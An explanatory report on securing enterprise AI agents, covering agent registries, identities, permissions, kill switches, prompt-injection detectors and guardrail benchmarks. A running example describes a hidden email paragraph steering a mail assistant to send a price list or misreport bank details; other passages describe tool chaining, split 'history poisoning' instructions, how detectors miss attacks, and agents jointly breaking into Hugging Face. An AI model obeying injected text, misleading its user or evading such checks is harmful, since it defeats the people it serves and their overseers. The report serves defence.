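Agents that run inside a cloud service may never send traffic across the company's network, so vendors look for them through the cloud provider. The August edition of Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) describes a connection that lists the models, datasets and agents in a customer's Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts. The connection shows which agents exist and what they depend on, but not which emails they are reading.

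The hardest actions to catch are those that look normal. Mishra and Shah describe an agent that collects competitors' prices from the web every week. Hidden instructions on one page lead it to change files on the machine where it runs. Visiting the page was part of its task, and changing local files creates no network traffic. An attacker can also get an agent to combine approved tools into a harmful sequence, such as retrieving a password and then sending a message. Palo Alto Networks now tests customers' agents for this "tool chaining". A product that checks each call separately could approve both steps.

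### Recognising agents that visit a website

The monitoring described so far covers a company's own staff and software. A website operator trying to tell whether a visitor is a person or someone else's agent has no sensor on the visitor's device and can't see the visitor's prompts.

In *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026), Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the detection company Resemble AI, explains how websites detect agents. Some agents identify themselves in a header or with a cryptographic signature, while others don't but leave the usual traces of browser automation software. An agent that disguises those traces is nearly impossible to catch with tools that rely on them, so the site has to study how the visitor moves the pointer, types and scrolls, and how quickly clicks follow each other. Many sessions with the same goal can suggest a coordinated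 group of agents.

These signals could help a supplier recognise that the employee's assistant is visiting its order page, but the supplier couldn't tell from them whether the assistant was following her instructions or ones injected through an email.

They are also of little use to her own employer. Ahmed points out that employees' agents use their owners' credentials, so in most logs an agent looks like a very busy employee. He recommends starting with the records of OAuth consent, the step in which a user gives an outside application access to an account. An application that can read a whole mailbox and that only one employee has approved is a good candidate for an agent the security team doesn't know about.

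### Why a complete log doesn't show whose instruction it was

Even if the company has logged everything from the employee's request to the harmless summary, it can't tell from the log why the model sent the price list, because a tool call doesn't record which sentence of the input led to it.

Now suppose a colleague asks the same assistant to read the supplier's email and send whatever the supplier needs, and this time the email openly asks for the price list. The first employee asked only for a summary, but the colleague let the assistant decide what to send. Even so, the tool calls may be identical, including the recipient, and the mail server records a message from an employee's account both times.

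An investigator with the full text can compare the request with the email and infer from their meaning that the hidden paragraph was probably responsible. This inference is less certain when the assistant has read forty emails or follows instructions saved weeks earlier. The investigator could test it by rerunning the task without the paragraph to see whether the assistant still sends the list. This would take several runs and the model's exact input, including the system prompt, which Anthropic's hook leaves out. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because it would produce the explanation from the same text that misled it.

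Network records are still valuable because, as Chuvakin points out, the agent under investigation writes its own logs, while the firewall's record is independent. But the firewall can only confirm what the agent reached. Giving each agent its own identity helps a little more. Palo Alto Networks' customers have been able to do this since October through Idira, the company's identity product, according to the Agent Security Index. The log could then show that the assistant, not the employee, sent the price list, but not whether the assistant was acting for her or for the person who wrote the email.

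## How control planes list, restrict and stop agents

Separate identities for agents are one part of what vendors call a control plane, a central system that lists an organisation's agents, sets their permissions and can stop them. The idea comes from how companies manage staff. A new employee gets a manager, an account and access to certain folders, and the company closes the account when she leaves. Microsoft, Cisco and 1Password sold products for managing people's access before extending them to agents.

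Microsoft's control plane, Agent 365, went on general sale at the start of May 2026. It costs $15 per user per month, or comes with the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Microsoft charges for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, so a company with 1,000 such people would pay $180,000 a year at the list price, however many agents they had.

Several functions in the launch announcement were still previews, which customers can try before Microsoft considers them finished. Pozin and Baroudi (2026), in *What's New in Agent 365*, marked which was which:

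| Step | Released in May 2026 | In preview, or promised for June |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Registry, ownership, approval of new agents | Sync with Amazon and Google clouds; finding OpenClaw on Windows devices |
| Identify | Access rules for agents that use a person's access | The same rules for agents with their own access |
| Permit | Allowing or blocking tools; rules against data leaks | Limits on what OpenClaw may do |
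| Record | Activity figures; legal searches of agents' conversations | Searching the logs for threats |
| Compare with policy | Risk flags; alerts about unusual data access | Threat detection; checks for excessive permissions |
| Stop | Blocking or deleting an agent in the registry | Blocking a tool call or a local coding agent while it runs |

The right-hand column contains most of the functions that would act against an attack in progress.

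### Registering an agent and its owner

A useful registry entry records what the agent is for, who owns it, where it runs, and which data and tools it can reach. Agent 365 has fields for all of these, but Pozin and Baroudi say in a footnote that some agents supply only part of the information, depending on the platform and how they were built.

The owner matters because assessing an alert often requires information that only a person can give, such as whether the mail assistant is supposed to send price lists to suppliers. Agents lose their owners when people change jobs. Agent 365 shows administrators which agents have no owner, and a rule can automatically assign a new one, though that person may know nothing about the agent. Automatic assignment initially works only for agents made with Microsoft's Agent Builder.

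Employees can also submit a new agent for approval. An administrator reviews the data and permissions it requests, then publishes or rejects it. This process covers only the agents that employees submit, so Microsoft needs other ways to find the rest.

Agent 365's registry sync copies details of agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud into its own registry. Microsoft planned to let administrators delete these agents at first, and to add starting and stopping later. An administrator has to connect each outside platform before the sync works, so it would miss an agent in an Amazon account that a sales team had opened with its own credit card.

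Controlling agents on laptops requires software on the device. Microsoft started with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that employees can install themselves. Customers in its early-access programme could see which Windows devices had OpenClaw and use Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to block "common ways" of running it. Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line coding agent later, so at launch the function did not help companies whose developers ran Claude Code on Macs.

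CrowdStrike (2026) launched Falcon Guardian for Windows and macOS in September. According to CrowdStrike, it lists running and dormant agents and shows who deployed each one. Administrators can set which agents may run, and the software blocks the others. This enforcement was the main addition to CrowdStrike's earlier product, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026).

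All the later steps depend on this first one, because an unregistered agent has no identity of its own for an administrator to restrict and no entry to block. It can still open the price list through the account of whoever installed it.

### Giving the agent an identity

Microsoft separates agents that act for a user, such as one that organises her inbox, from agents that have their own accounts, such as one that sorts support tickets overnight. Agents that act for a user have delegated access, meaning they can use some or all of that user's rights.

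Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can apply Conditional Access rules to both delegated agents and agents that work behind the scenes under their own accounts. Before granting access, it checks who or what is asking and whether there are signs that someone has taken over the account. As of May, Microsoft had released these rules only for delegated agents. The rules for agents with their own accounts were still in preview, although Microsoft listed those agents as generally available in Agent 365.

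A shared login defeats most of these controls. If the employee gives an agent her password, or lets it use a browser where she is already signed in, the mail system records the agent's actions under her name. The company can't give the agent fewer rights than she has, and an administrator can't stop it at the mail system without locking her out too. CrowdStrike (2026) describes agents as often having the full permissions of the users they serve, so the practice is probably widespread.

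People can also share access without handing over a password. Pozin and Baroudi warn about agents whose MCP tools use "maker credentials", the login of the person who built the agent. Suppose a sales director built the mail assistant this way and a trainee now uses it. The assistant can open the price list for her even though she has no right to see it, and a stranger can reach the list through the assistant by emailing her. Agent 365 lets a security team search for agents with this flaw, though the search was still in preview.

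CrowdStrike's identity product, Agentic IdP, gives each agent its own identity and grants access only for the length of a task. The agent never gets more rights than the person who started it, according to a CrowdStrike interview with the technology news site SiliconANGLE. In the same interview, CrowdStrike argued that separate identities could help in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where more than a thousand agents worked together on a break-in. Separate identities would help investigators tell the agents apart, but they would restrict the agents only on systems that check those identities. An outside platform has no reason to check with the identity service of the company whose agents are attacking it.

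### Keeping passwords away from the agent

1Password, the password manager company, focuses on agents' credentials. *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in the company's own research, 40 percent of developers let AI agents keep access to systems or credentials after a task ended. 1Password sells tools to prevent this, so the figure deserves some caution, but the mistake is easy to make.

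1Password released Unified Access in March to discover, secure and audit the access that people, machines and agents have (1Password, 2026). Some MCP gateways and AI browsers connect to it. 1Password names two gateway makers, Natoma and Runlayer, whose products insert a credential into an agent's session when the agent uses it.

In July, 1Password added Privileged Access, for sensitive systems such as databases and cloud infrastructure. When an agent needs to work on a database, the product creates an account limited to that task and deletes it afterward. It writes the permissions into the database's own access rules, and the agent never needs the underlying credential, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026).

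This protects well against injections in which hidden text tells the agent to reveal a password, because the agent has none to reveal. It also limits how long an attacker can benefit, because the account is temporary. But the mail assistant can send a file without knowing a password. It only needs an open session with the mail system, and the employee's request to summarise an email is a legitimate reason to open one.

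### Granting permission for a task

Agent 365 lets an administrator allow or block tools, such as Microsoft's MCP servers, across the whole company. Blocking the mail tool would stop the price list from leaving by email, but it would also keep every other agent from using the tool. Microsoft's access packages define which resources a particular agent can use. Administrators can also combine access and data rules into templates and apply one whenever they approve an agent.

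Cisco aims for even narrower permissions. Its Zero Trust Access for AI agents grants permissions by task, according to CRN's *Cisco Unveils Zero Trust For AI Agents*. ("Zero trust" means checking each request instead of trusting anything already inside the network.) The checks run at an MCP gateway. Duo, Cisco's identity product, ties each agent to a human owner and checks the agent's permissions at every tool call, so a company could let the assistant use the tool that reads messages but block the one that sends them. Cisco also issues agents short-lived tokens, which give temporary access to a tool (Cisco, 2026).

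Some of these features were unfinished when Cisco described them. Duo listed support for Amazon's agent gateway and some open-source ones, but was still inviting customers to request early access to its gateway integrations. It listed support for Cisco's own AI Defense as "coming soon". Cisco also used the future tense for the part of its Agent Gateway that identifies the agent's process on a device.

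The hard part of a task-based permission is deciding what the task is. If the company derives the task from an employee's request, such as "summarise this email", the agent needs only a tool that reads mail, and sending a file falls outside the task. If the agent states its own task, one compromised by prompt injection can ask to send a price list and give a plausible business reason, because it already treats the attacker's goal as part of its work. Cisco promises "intent-based access controls" that let agents use tools for the right reason. A buyer should find out where the product gets that reason and whether text from an email can change it.

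Even when permissions are based on the employee's own words, a vaguer request gives the agent broader permissions. People want agents partly so that they don't have to spell out each step. "Deal with my supplier emails" could reasonably require the agent to read messages, open price lists and send replies, and the attacker needs no other tools.

### Recording actions and comparing them with policy

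To check an agent's behaviour, the control plane needs a record of its actions, the identity behind each one and a rule to compare them with. Agent 365 uses several Microsoft products for this. Purview, which handles data protection, lets lawyers search an agent's conversations and review the documents it opened, and can place those records under legal hold so that nobody deletes them. It also raises an alert when an agent's use of data looks unusual. Alerts from Purview, Defender and Entra appear next to the agent's name in the registry, where administrators can block the agent.

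CrowdStrike describes Falcon Guardian's record of an agent's work as a "causal chain" that runs from the user's prompt through the agent's identity and tool calls to each later action on the system. For an agent on a laptop, the record could show that a request to summarise an email came before a command that opened the price list and a connection that sent it out. An investigator would otherwise have to assemble that sequence from several logs.

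"Causal" is too strong a word for this record, which, like any other log, doesn't show whose instruction the model was following. In November CrowdStrike said its planned purchase of Fiddler would add the reasoning behind every agent action, though a model's own account of its reasons would be weak evidence.

Some misbehaviour breaks no written rule, so vendors also compare agents with their own past behaviour. CrowdStrike (2026) announced Agent Insider Threat Detection in November. According to the company's autumn release page, it learns what is normal for each agent and its owner and flags departures from it. The method should suit an agent with a narrow job. If a mail assistant has written 4,000 summaries and never sent a file, its first attachment to an unknown address is easy to notice, but the same attachment would be much harder to notice if the assistant already sent twenty price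 lists a week to new customers. A new agent also has almost no history for comparison.

### Stopping an agent

An administrator can block or delete an agent in the Agent 365 registry. Microsoft also planned to preview a faster response in June, in which Defender would block a coding agent on a device if, for example, it tried to steal data. Pozin and Baroudi describe a similar preview feature, with an example close to the attack on the mail assistant. An agent misuses its access to an email server, and Defender blocks the call that would send the message and alerts the security team. They don't explain how Defender decides that the call is suspicious.

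In September, CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that it had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect, but it launched one on 3 November. Its autumn release page describes a switch that uses the sensor on the device to terminate a malicious agent and keep it from running again anywhere in the organisation. A defender can also cut off the agent's network access, according to the CrowdStrike press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026).

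At launch, CrowdStrike's kill switch seems only to have blocked an agent's access to its AI models through a connected gateway. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) described this limit and reported that CrowdStrike planned termination on the device "soon" but gave no date. The summary of the company's own launch post supports this reading, since CrowdStrike (2026) promises quick control over model access and a "foundation" for wider containment. It would be worth asking for a demonstration before buying the switch to stop agents on laptops.

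Cutting off an agent's access to its model is a sensible way to stop it, because it can't choose its next step without a model. But any tool call it has already made will go ahead. Like any gateway control, the block also misses an agent that reaches its model by another route.

Straiker, a smaller vendor, has a switch that can take away an agent's tools, freeze its memory, suspend one session or take all of a company's agents offline. The more limited options are useful because, after only one alert, security teams may hesitate to shut down an agent that handles customers' orders.

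All these switches act on the customer's own agents. Two members of the US Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face incident. According to Quartz, as quoted by Slashdot, the bill would require companies that make models to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend them. Any of these actions would affect everyone who uses the model.

A kill switch may act too late to stop a prompt injection attack. CrowdStrike relies on an authorised administrator to trigger its switch, which guards against shutting down useful agents by mistake. But the attack on the mail assistant needs only two tool calls after the model reads the hidden paragraph, so it would probably be over before anyone opened the alert. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, called a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" because it may not undo messages already sent or data already accessed. The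 switch could still stop the assistant from stealing the next file or mailing the same hidden paragraph to the employee's colleagues.

Microsoft's launch announcement for Agent 365 and CrowdStrike's for Falcon Guardian show what functions the companies offer but give little information about how well they work, and neither includes a measured rate of attacks stopped. Analysts quoted by Slashdot expect to learn how effective the kill switch is only after companies have used it widely in live systems.

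### Why an injected agent passes the checks

Suppose the employee's company has followed all of this advice by the time the supplier's email arrives. The registry lists the mail assistant, with her as its owner. The assistant has its own identity, delegated access to her mailbox and files, and approved tools for reading and sending mail.

The assistant's registry entry is still correct after it reads the hidden paragraph. Its identity is genuine and it signs in from the usual place, so Entra has no stolen account to detect. It can open the price list because its user can, and an administrator has approved the tool it uses to send mail. The attacker has changed only what the assistant uses its access for. David C warned about this kind of "confusable deputy".

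CrowdStrike similarly said, when announcing the Fiddler deal, that an agent can hold valid credentials and approved tools and still ignore its instructions. It was arguing for closer monitoring of agents that go wrong by themselves, but an agent that follows someone else's instructions can also hold valid credentials and approved tools.

A control plane can therefore do most about injection before the email arrives, by limiting what the assistant can do on anyone's behalf. Permissions differ a good deal in how much they help:

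| Permission or control | Effect on the theft of the price list | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read mail but not send it | Stops the theft by email | The employee has to send replies herself |
| The assistant can't open the price-list folder | Stops the theft of this file | It can't answer questions about prices; the mailbox is still exposed |
| It can send mail only to colleagues | Blocks the outside address | It can't write to customers or suppliers |
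| It can send mail to approved suppliers | Blocks an unknown address | Fails if the attacker controls an approved supplier's mailbox |
| It can't send confidential files outside the company | Blocks the file if it carries the right label | Text copied into the message may need a separate check |
| It has only the employee's own rights | None, because she can open the list | Still protects files that she can't open |
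| Its access expires after the task | None, because the theft happens during the task | Limits later misuse |
| It never receives her password | None | Protects the password itself |

Microsoft Purview can block an agent from emailing a confidential file to an outside recipient. Employees can keep an assistant that sends mail, and the rule works the same way whether the employee, an attacker or a mistake prompted the message. It depends on someone having marked the file as confidential, or on software that recognises it as such.

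The controls in the first three rows give firmer protection by removing abilities the employee may have wanted the assistant to have. A ban on sending mail suits an assistant that only summarises, but it doesn't work for the colleague who asks the assistant to send suppliers whatever they need. In that case, the company has to rely on rules about recipients and files instead.

None of the controls in the table stops the assistant from misleading its user. If the hidden paragraph contains an instruction to report that the supplier's bank details have changed, the assistant can do so in an ordinary summary, without opening another file or sending a message. The employee may then pay the attacker herself, using her own valid identity and payment permissions. To prevent this, a person or a detector has to recognise the paragraph as a prompt injection before the model processes it.

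## How prompt-injection detectors decide

Most detectors process the supplier's email in much the same way. They extract the text, split it into pieces and normalise them by undoing odd spellings or encodings. They then score each piece and compare the score with a threshold. Depending on the result, they block the email, replace it, warn someone or only write a log entry. A fault at any of these steps can let the hidden paragraph through, however good the scoring model is.

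### From the email to a verdict

An email or web page usually arrives as HTML, which mixes the visible text with layout code, comments and hidden fields. An agent may read the HTML itself, a simplified version in Markdown, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers produce for screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. A detector that checks a cleaned-up copy is therefore of little use if the agent reads the original.

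A page's format affects detection even when the whole injection survives conversion. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B the same attacked pages as HTML, Markdown and accessibility trees. The model flagged about 74 percent of the pages in the best single format, and 88 percent when a flag in any of the three counted. A product could run all three checks, but it would cost about three times as much and produce the false alarms of all three.

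Detectors often split long text before scoring it. BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector from the same paper, uses overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest score of any window. If it used the average, one malicious paragraph would hardly change the score of a long newsletter. The overlap makes a split less likely to cut an injection in half. But a longer page has more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm.

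An attacker can also split an instruction across several documents. InfoQ (2026) describes "history poisoning", in which an agent retrieves pieces of data that look harmless individually but together form an instruction. The defence it describes resends all earlier responses to the detector with each new one, so each check covers more text than the last.

Normalising gives the scoring step plain text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guardrail for Russian and English that skips normalising and is instead trained on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests. It wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of ordinary harmless requests, but 26.2 percent of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for people who switch between the two languages.

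The detector then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags a text whenever "unsafe" scores higher than "safe", which is equivalent to a threshold of 50 percent. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each page format and also tried higher ones. On Markdown pages, raising the threshold cut false positives from 7.4 to 0.9 percent but also lowered recall from about 94 to 84 percent, as can be calculated from their published scores.

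A threshold can also depend on earlier scans. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), the open-source detector prompt-shield tracks near misses from each source. In one test, after ten scans from one source scored below the threshold, it blocked a later message from that source that it would otherwise have let through. This could help against someone who keeps adjusting an attack, if the detector can tell that the attempts come from the same source.

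The application that calls the detector usually determines what happens after a verdict. When Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe-Guard to protect an agent, they replaced each flagged page with a notice and let the agent continue. For the mail assistant, this would stop the attack but leave the employee without her summary. Removing only the flagged window would keep most of the email but could leave part of the attack in place. Logging the verdict wouldn't stop the attack, and a warning would leave the decision to the employee, who can't see the hidden paragraph.

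Logging is still a sensible way to start. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Uber first runs the guardrail for its customer-facing agents in a "shadow mode", observing real traffic without blocking any of it. Uber uses this period to find legitimate requests that its rules don't yet allow. Once blocking is on, the agent has to wait for each verdict, so Uber can't use a slow model for every check. Several kinds of detector exist in large part because of speed and cost.

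### Pattern rules and lists of known attacks

The simplest detectors search for wording typical of an attack, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. They use regular expressions, search patterns that match many variants of a phrase. These rules are fast, and an analyst can see exactly which one matched.

Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that were not used to design the tool. The rules caught about 92 percent of attacks that openly overrode the model's instructions and about 99 percent of attempts to extract data. They caught only 35 to 45 percent of subtler indirect injections, which lacked the usual override words. Munirathinam develops prompt-shield, but a developer has little reason to understate the tool's performance on indirect injections.

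Rules also miss paraphrases and attacks in languages the rule writers didn't plan for. A rule will probably match the hidden paragraph if it begins by cancelling the assistant's instructions, but a polite request for the current price list may contain nothing to match.

Some detectors instead compare new text with a store of earlier attacks. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flag any text whose embedding is close to that of a known attack. This can catch a reworded copy of a known attack, but it can't catch an attack unlike any in the store.

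### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, so nobody has to write down the patterns. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), both much smaller than the models that run agents. Several detectors published by Protect AI and the research model PIGuard are based on DeBERTa, a small model for analysing text.

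The DeBERTa detectors return a score, not a written answer. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* argues that they therefore can't be jailbroken the way a chatbot can, though an attacker may still find text that they misclassify.

Classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but they can fail on material unlike their training examples. Mozilla.ai tested several classifiers on attacks hidden in emails and tables. Version 2 of Protect AI's detector flagged 58 percent of the malicious emails but only 4 percent of the malicious tables. PIGuard flagged 96 percent of the emails and 94 percent of the tables.

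Those results are weak evidence of how PIGuard would classify an ordinary email, because the harmless examples in the test were chat prompts. A detector that flagged anything resembling an email would have separated the attacks from the harmless prompts perfectly. Classifiers can also wrongly flag harmless text that uses the vocabulary of an attack, such as an employee's question about prompt injection. According to Munirathinam, PIGuard's developers designed it to reduce these errors.

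### How BrowseSafe-Guard learns from paired pages

The flaw in Mozilla.ai's test can do more damage in training data. If the attacked pages in a training set come mostly from forums and the clean ones mostly from shops, a classifier can get most answers right by learning to recognise forums. It will then flag harmless forum pages and miss attacks in shop pages.

Chen and colleagues, who work at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, avoid this by pairing each attacked page with a clean copy that is identical except for the injection. They collected 38,675 such pairs and trained on 29,500 of them. BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. Both start from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

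Training means adjusting the model to reduce a penalty, which the loss function calculates. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, the loss is:

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

- f(x) is the detector's score for a page. Zero means that the detector rates an attack and a clean page as equally likely, and a higher score means an attack is more likely.
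- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer on a single page. The 1 stands for "attack" and the 0 for "clean". For the attacked page the penalty is ln(1 + e^(−f(x⁺))), which shrinks as the score rises. For the clean page it is ln(1 + e^(f(x⁻))), which shrinks as the score falls.
- Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z). It is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows almost in step with z when z is large. Here it penalises the detector if the attacked page doesn't score clearly higher than its clean copy.
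- m is the margin by which the attacked page should score higher, set at 0.5.
- λ is the weight of this comparison relative to the rest of the loss. It is 0.75 for the text detector and 0.5 for the screenshot detector.

Suppose the text detector gives a forum page a score of 2 with the injection and 1.8 without it. Both scores mostly reflect the forum page, not the injection. The two BCE penalties average about 1.04, and the comparison adds 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64, for a total of 1.68. If the clean copy scored −2 instead, the total would be only about 0.15.

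The topic of the page can't lower the penalty in this way. If the detector adds a point to every forum page, both copies gain the point and the difference between them stays the same. The extra point lowers the BCE penalty for the attacked copy but raises it for the clean one. Only a difference between the copies can reliably lower the penalty, and by design that difference is the injection. The clean copy also keeps the original's button labels and help text, so the detector learns that these ordinary instructions are harmless.

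In use, the detector receives one page at a time with no clean copy for comparison, so the loss includes the BCE terms, which train it to classify each page individually.

Pairing doesn't remove clues in the injected text itself. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, usually because it is English text on a non-English page. A detector could learn to flag English text in those settings, which would work poorly on an international company's mail, where languages are often mixed.

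The choice of attacks also limits what the detector can learn. Most of the injections come from real websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. An existing classifier and a set of 25 search patterns picked the candidates. Three large models then judged each page twice, and Chen and colleagues kept it if at least four of the six judgments found an injection. An attack that none of these filters flagged never reached the training set. About 96 percent of the injections use explicit wording, and just 398 are in the style the paper calls "stealth". Email accounts for only 1,355 of the pairs.

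The main advantage of such a small model is its price, which is roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower than that of the frontier models, the most capable general ones. Scanning 1,000 pages costs about $0.18 with the text detector and $18.95 to $180.61 with the frontier models. The $0.18 covers only the GPU time spent on the pages, so a company whose rented GPU sits idle half the day will pay more per page.

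The text detector takes between 81 and 213 milliseconds per page, depending on the form of the page. It also scored better than any of the large models in the paper on a combined measure of recall and false alarms, although training on pages from the same collection gave it an advantage.

### Asking a large model to judge

A developer can also give a general model a written policy and ask it whether a text breaks that policy. This needs no training examples, and the developer can change the detector by editing the policy. A large model can recognise a paraphrased attack, or one in a language that nobody planned for.

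One strict policy is to block any instruction in outside data. InfoQ describes "instruction detectors", large models that look for such instructions, obvious or subtle. This could work well for a weather service or a database, which should return only facts, but it would work badly for email, where suppliers routinely ask people to sign a form or confirm a delivery date.

Uber's engineers also object that relying on a general model requires someone to write a description of what the agent may do and update it whenever the agent gets a new tool or data source.

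Judges can be inconsistent as well. Mozilla.ai used FlowJudge, a small model made for grading, to judge whether an agent had chosen a suitable tool call. Its verdicts on the same calls agreed between runs only modestly more often than chance would predict. In one case it judged that a correct call met every criterion but still marked it down. FlowJudge was not built to grade tool calls, and much larger models may do better.

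Some large models refuse to answer when asked to judge a page. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42 percent of the attacked HTML pages and 18 percent of the clean ones. A product that uses such a judge needs a rule for refusals, because treating them as attacks would block many clean pages and treating them as clean would admit many attacks.

As Red Hat objected, a detector built on a language model can itself be misled by what it reads. BrowseSafe++ partly answers this objection. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model flagged that injection when used only as a detector. A second check can therefore help even if it uses the same model, at least against an attacker who hasn't designed the text to mislead both the agent and the detector.

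### Looking for a suspicious sequence of actions

The detectors described so far judge text. Cisco's Project Quarry, released as open source in October 2026, also checks what an agent does and in what order. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes it as a rule language for attacks that become apparent only across a series of individually harmless actions. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, it is modeled on Snort and YARA, two long-established tools that match network traffic and files against shared rules.

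Quarry uses classifiers and language models to score suspicious instructions, and exact rules to check commands, matching strings and the order of events. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, gives the example of an agent that opens a configuration file and then contacts an outside server. Either step may be part of the agent's job, but if the file contains passwords and the agent opens it before contacting the server, Quarry can flag the sequence and show an analyst the steps that triggered the rule.

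A company could write a similar rule for the mail assistant, to match when it reads a message from outside, then opens a confidential file, then tries to send something to an outside address. This rule would catch the theft of the price list even if no text detector had flagged the hidden paragraph. To prevent the theft, though, the check has to run before the assistant sends the file. Quarry can examine live agents as well as saved logs, but it relies on other software to block or quarantine an action.

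The rule would also flag the colleague's legitimate request that the assistant send the supplier whatever they need, because it produces the same three steps. It would miss the false bank details, because that attack only requires the assistant to write a misleading summary. Sequence rules work best when the agent's job is narrow enough that it rarely involves a dangerous combination of steps.

Cisco already uses Quarry in its commercial product, AI Defense, but there is little evidence of how well Quarry works. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test because investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, and most looked ordinary. Antipov reports that Cisco has not run Quarry on the real logs. Cisco's staff instead used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have raised an alarm, which is much easier when they already know how the attack unfolded.

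### Why the text doesn't show who had authority

A detector that receives only the sentence "Please send the current price list to this address" has to give it the same score wherever it comes from. If the employee types it, it is an instruction to her assistant. If her manager emails it to her, she would probably want the assistant to act on it, or at least to ask her. If a supplier sends it, it may be an ordinary request that she is free to refuse. If it appears in the hidden paragraph, it is an attack.

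It helps a detector to know where the text came from. Microsoft's Prompt Shields sorts text into two categories, so it can at least treat the employee's own words differently from the supplier's. But the manager's message and the supplier's both arrive as email. The sender's address may distinguish them, unless someone has taken over the manager's mailbox. Even a genuine address doesn't show whether the company allows that person to give the assistant orders.

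The danger also depends on what the agent can do. Zenity's *When the Watcher Needs Watching* points out that the same text can be harmless in a read-only chat and critical in an agent with many tools. Darktrace's *A New Security Challenge* makes a similar point about employees' prompts, whose meaning depends on the person's role, the systems they can access and what happens next. Both companies sell products that collect this context, but the argument doesn't depend on those products.

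The most useful context is probably the employee's own request. Chen and colleagues define an injection as an instruction that tries to redirect an agent away from its task, yet neither their detectors nor the large models they tested as judges received the task, so they had to classify each page from its content alone. This is often possible because most of the injections in the collection are explicit, and few legitimate web pages contain instructions for an AI agent to abandon its task, but it is much harder with a politely worded email.

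If a detector has information showing that the employee asked only for a summary, it can treat any request to send a file as outside the task. As with task-based permissions, this stops working when her request is as vague as "deal with my supplier emails". Uber's approach of defining what each agent is for has the same problem, since sending price lists to suppliers could easily be part of a mail assistant's job. The detector would then need the company's policy on which suppliers may have the list, which isn't in the email.

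## What accuracy figures show, and the cost of false alarms

Vendors routinely claim that their guardrails detect attacks with 95 to 98 percent accuracy or more, according to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so when attacks are rare, a detector can score well without catching any. If one email in 1,000 contains an injection, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate.

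Recall is more informative, but a buyer still needs to know which attacks the vendor used. Mindgard says vendors' test sets are full of well-known, obvious attacks that any competent guardrail should catch. Customers who can't write better attacks often ask the vendor how to test the product, which Mindgard compares to "marking your own homework". Mindgard has an interest in this argument because it sells guardrail testing and advises buyers to hire independent testers. The buyer also needs the false-positive rate, a description of the harmless content used to measure it, and the threshold that produced both the recall and false-positive figures.

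### Four products on one test set

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) compared guardrails from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Lakera with DKnownAI Guard, which the researchers' own company makes. The researchers drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests, then reviewed each one by hand. They judged that a guardrail should block 852 and allow the other 166.

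| Product | Threats it blocked (of 852) | Harmless entries it blocked (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard came first in both columns, but it beat AWS by just one of the 166 harmless entries. With so few entries, chance can shift a rate of 10 percent by about five points either way, so the right-hand column is too uncertain to rank the products. The gap in recall between the top two products and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

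Even so, that gap may have little to do with prompt injection. The test mixes injections with requests for hate speech, pornography and violence, and Li and colleagues don't give separate results for each. A product that missed mostly hate speech could get the same score as one that missed mostly malicious emails. The rules for counting a block also differed between products. Any severity above zero counted for Microsoft's harmful-content filter, while Lakera's detectors had to report one of their two highest confidence levels. A looser rule for Lakera could have raised both its recall and its false alarms.

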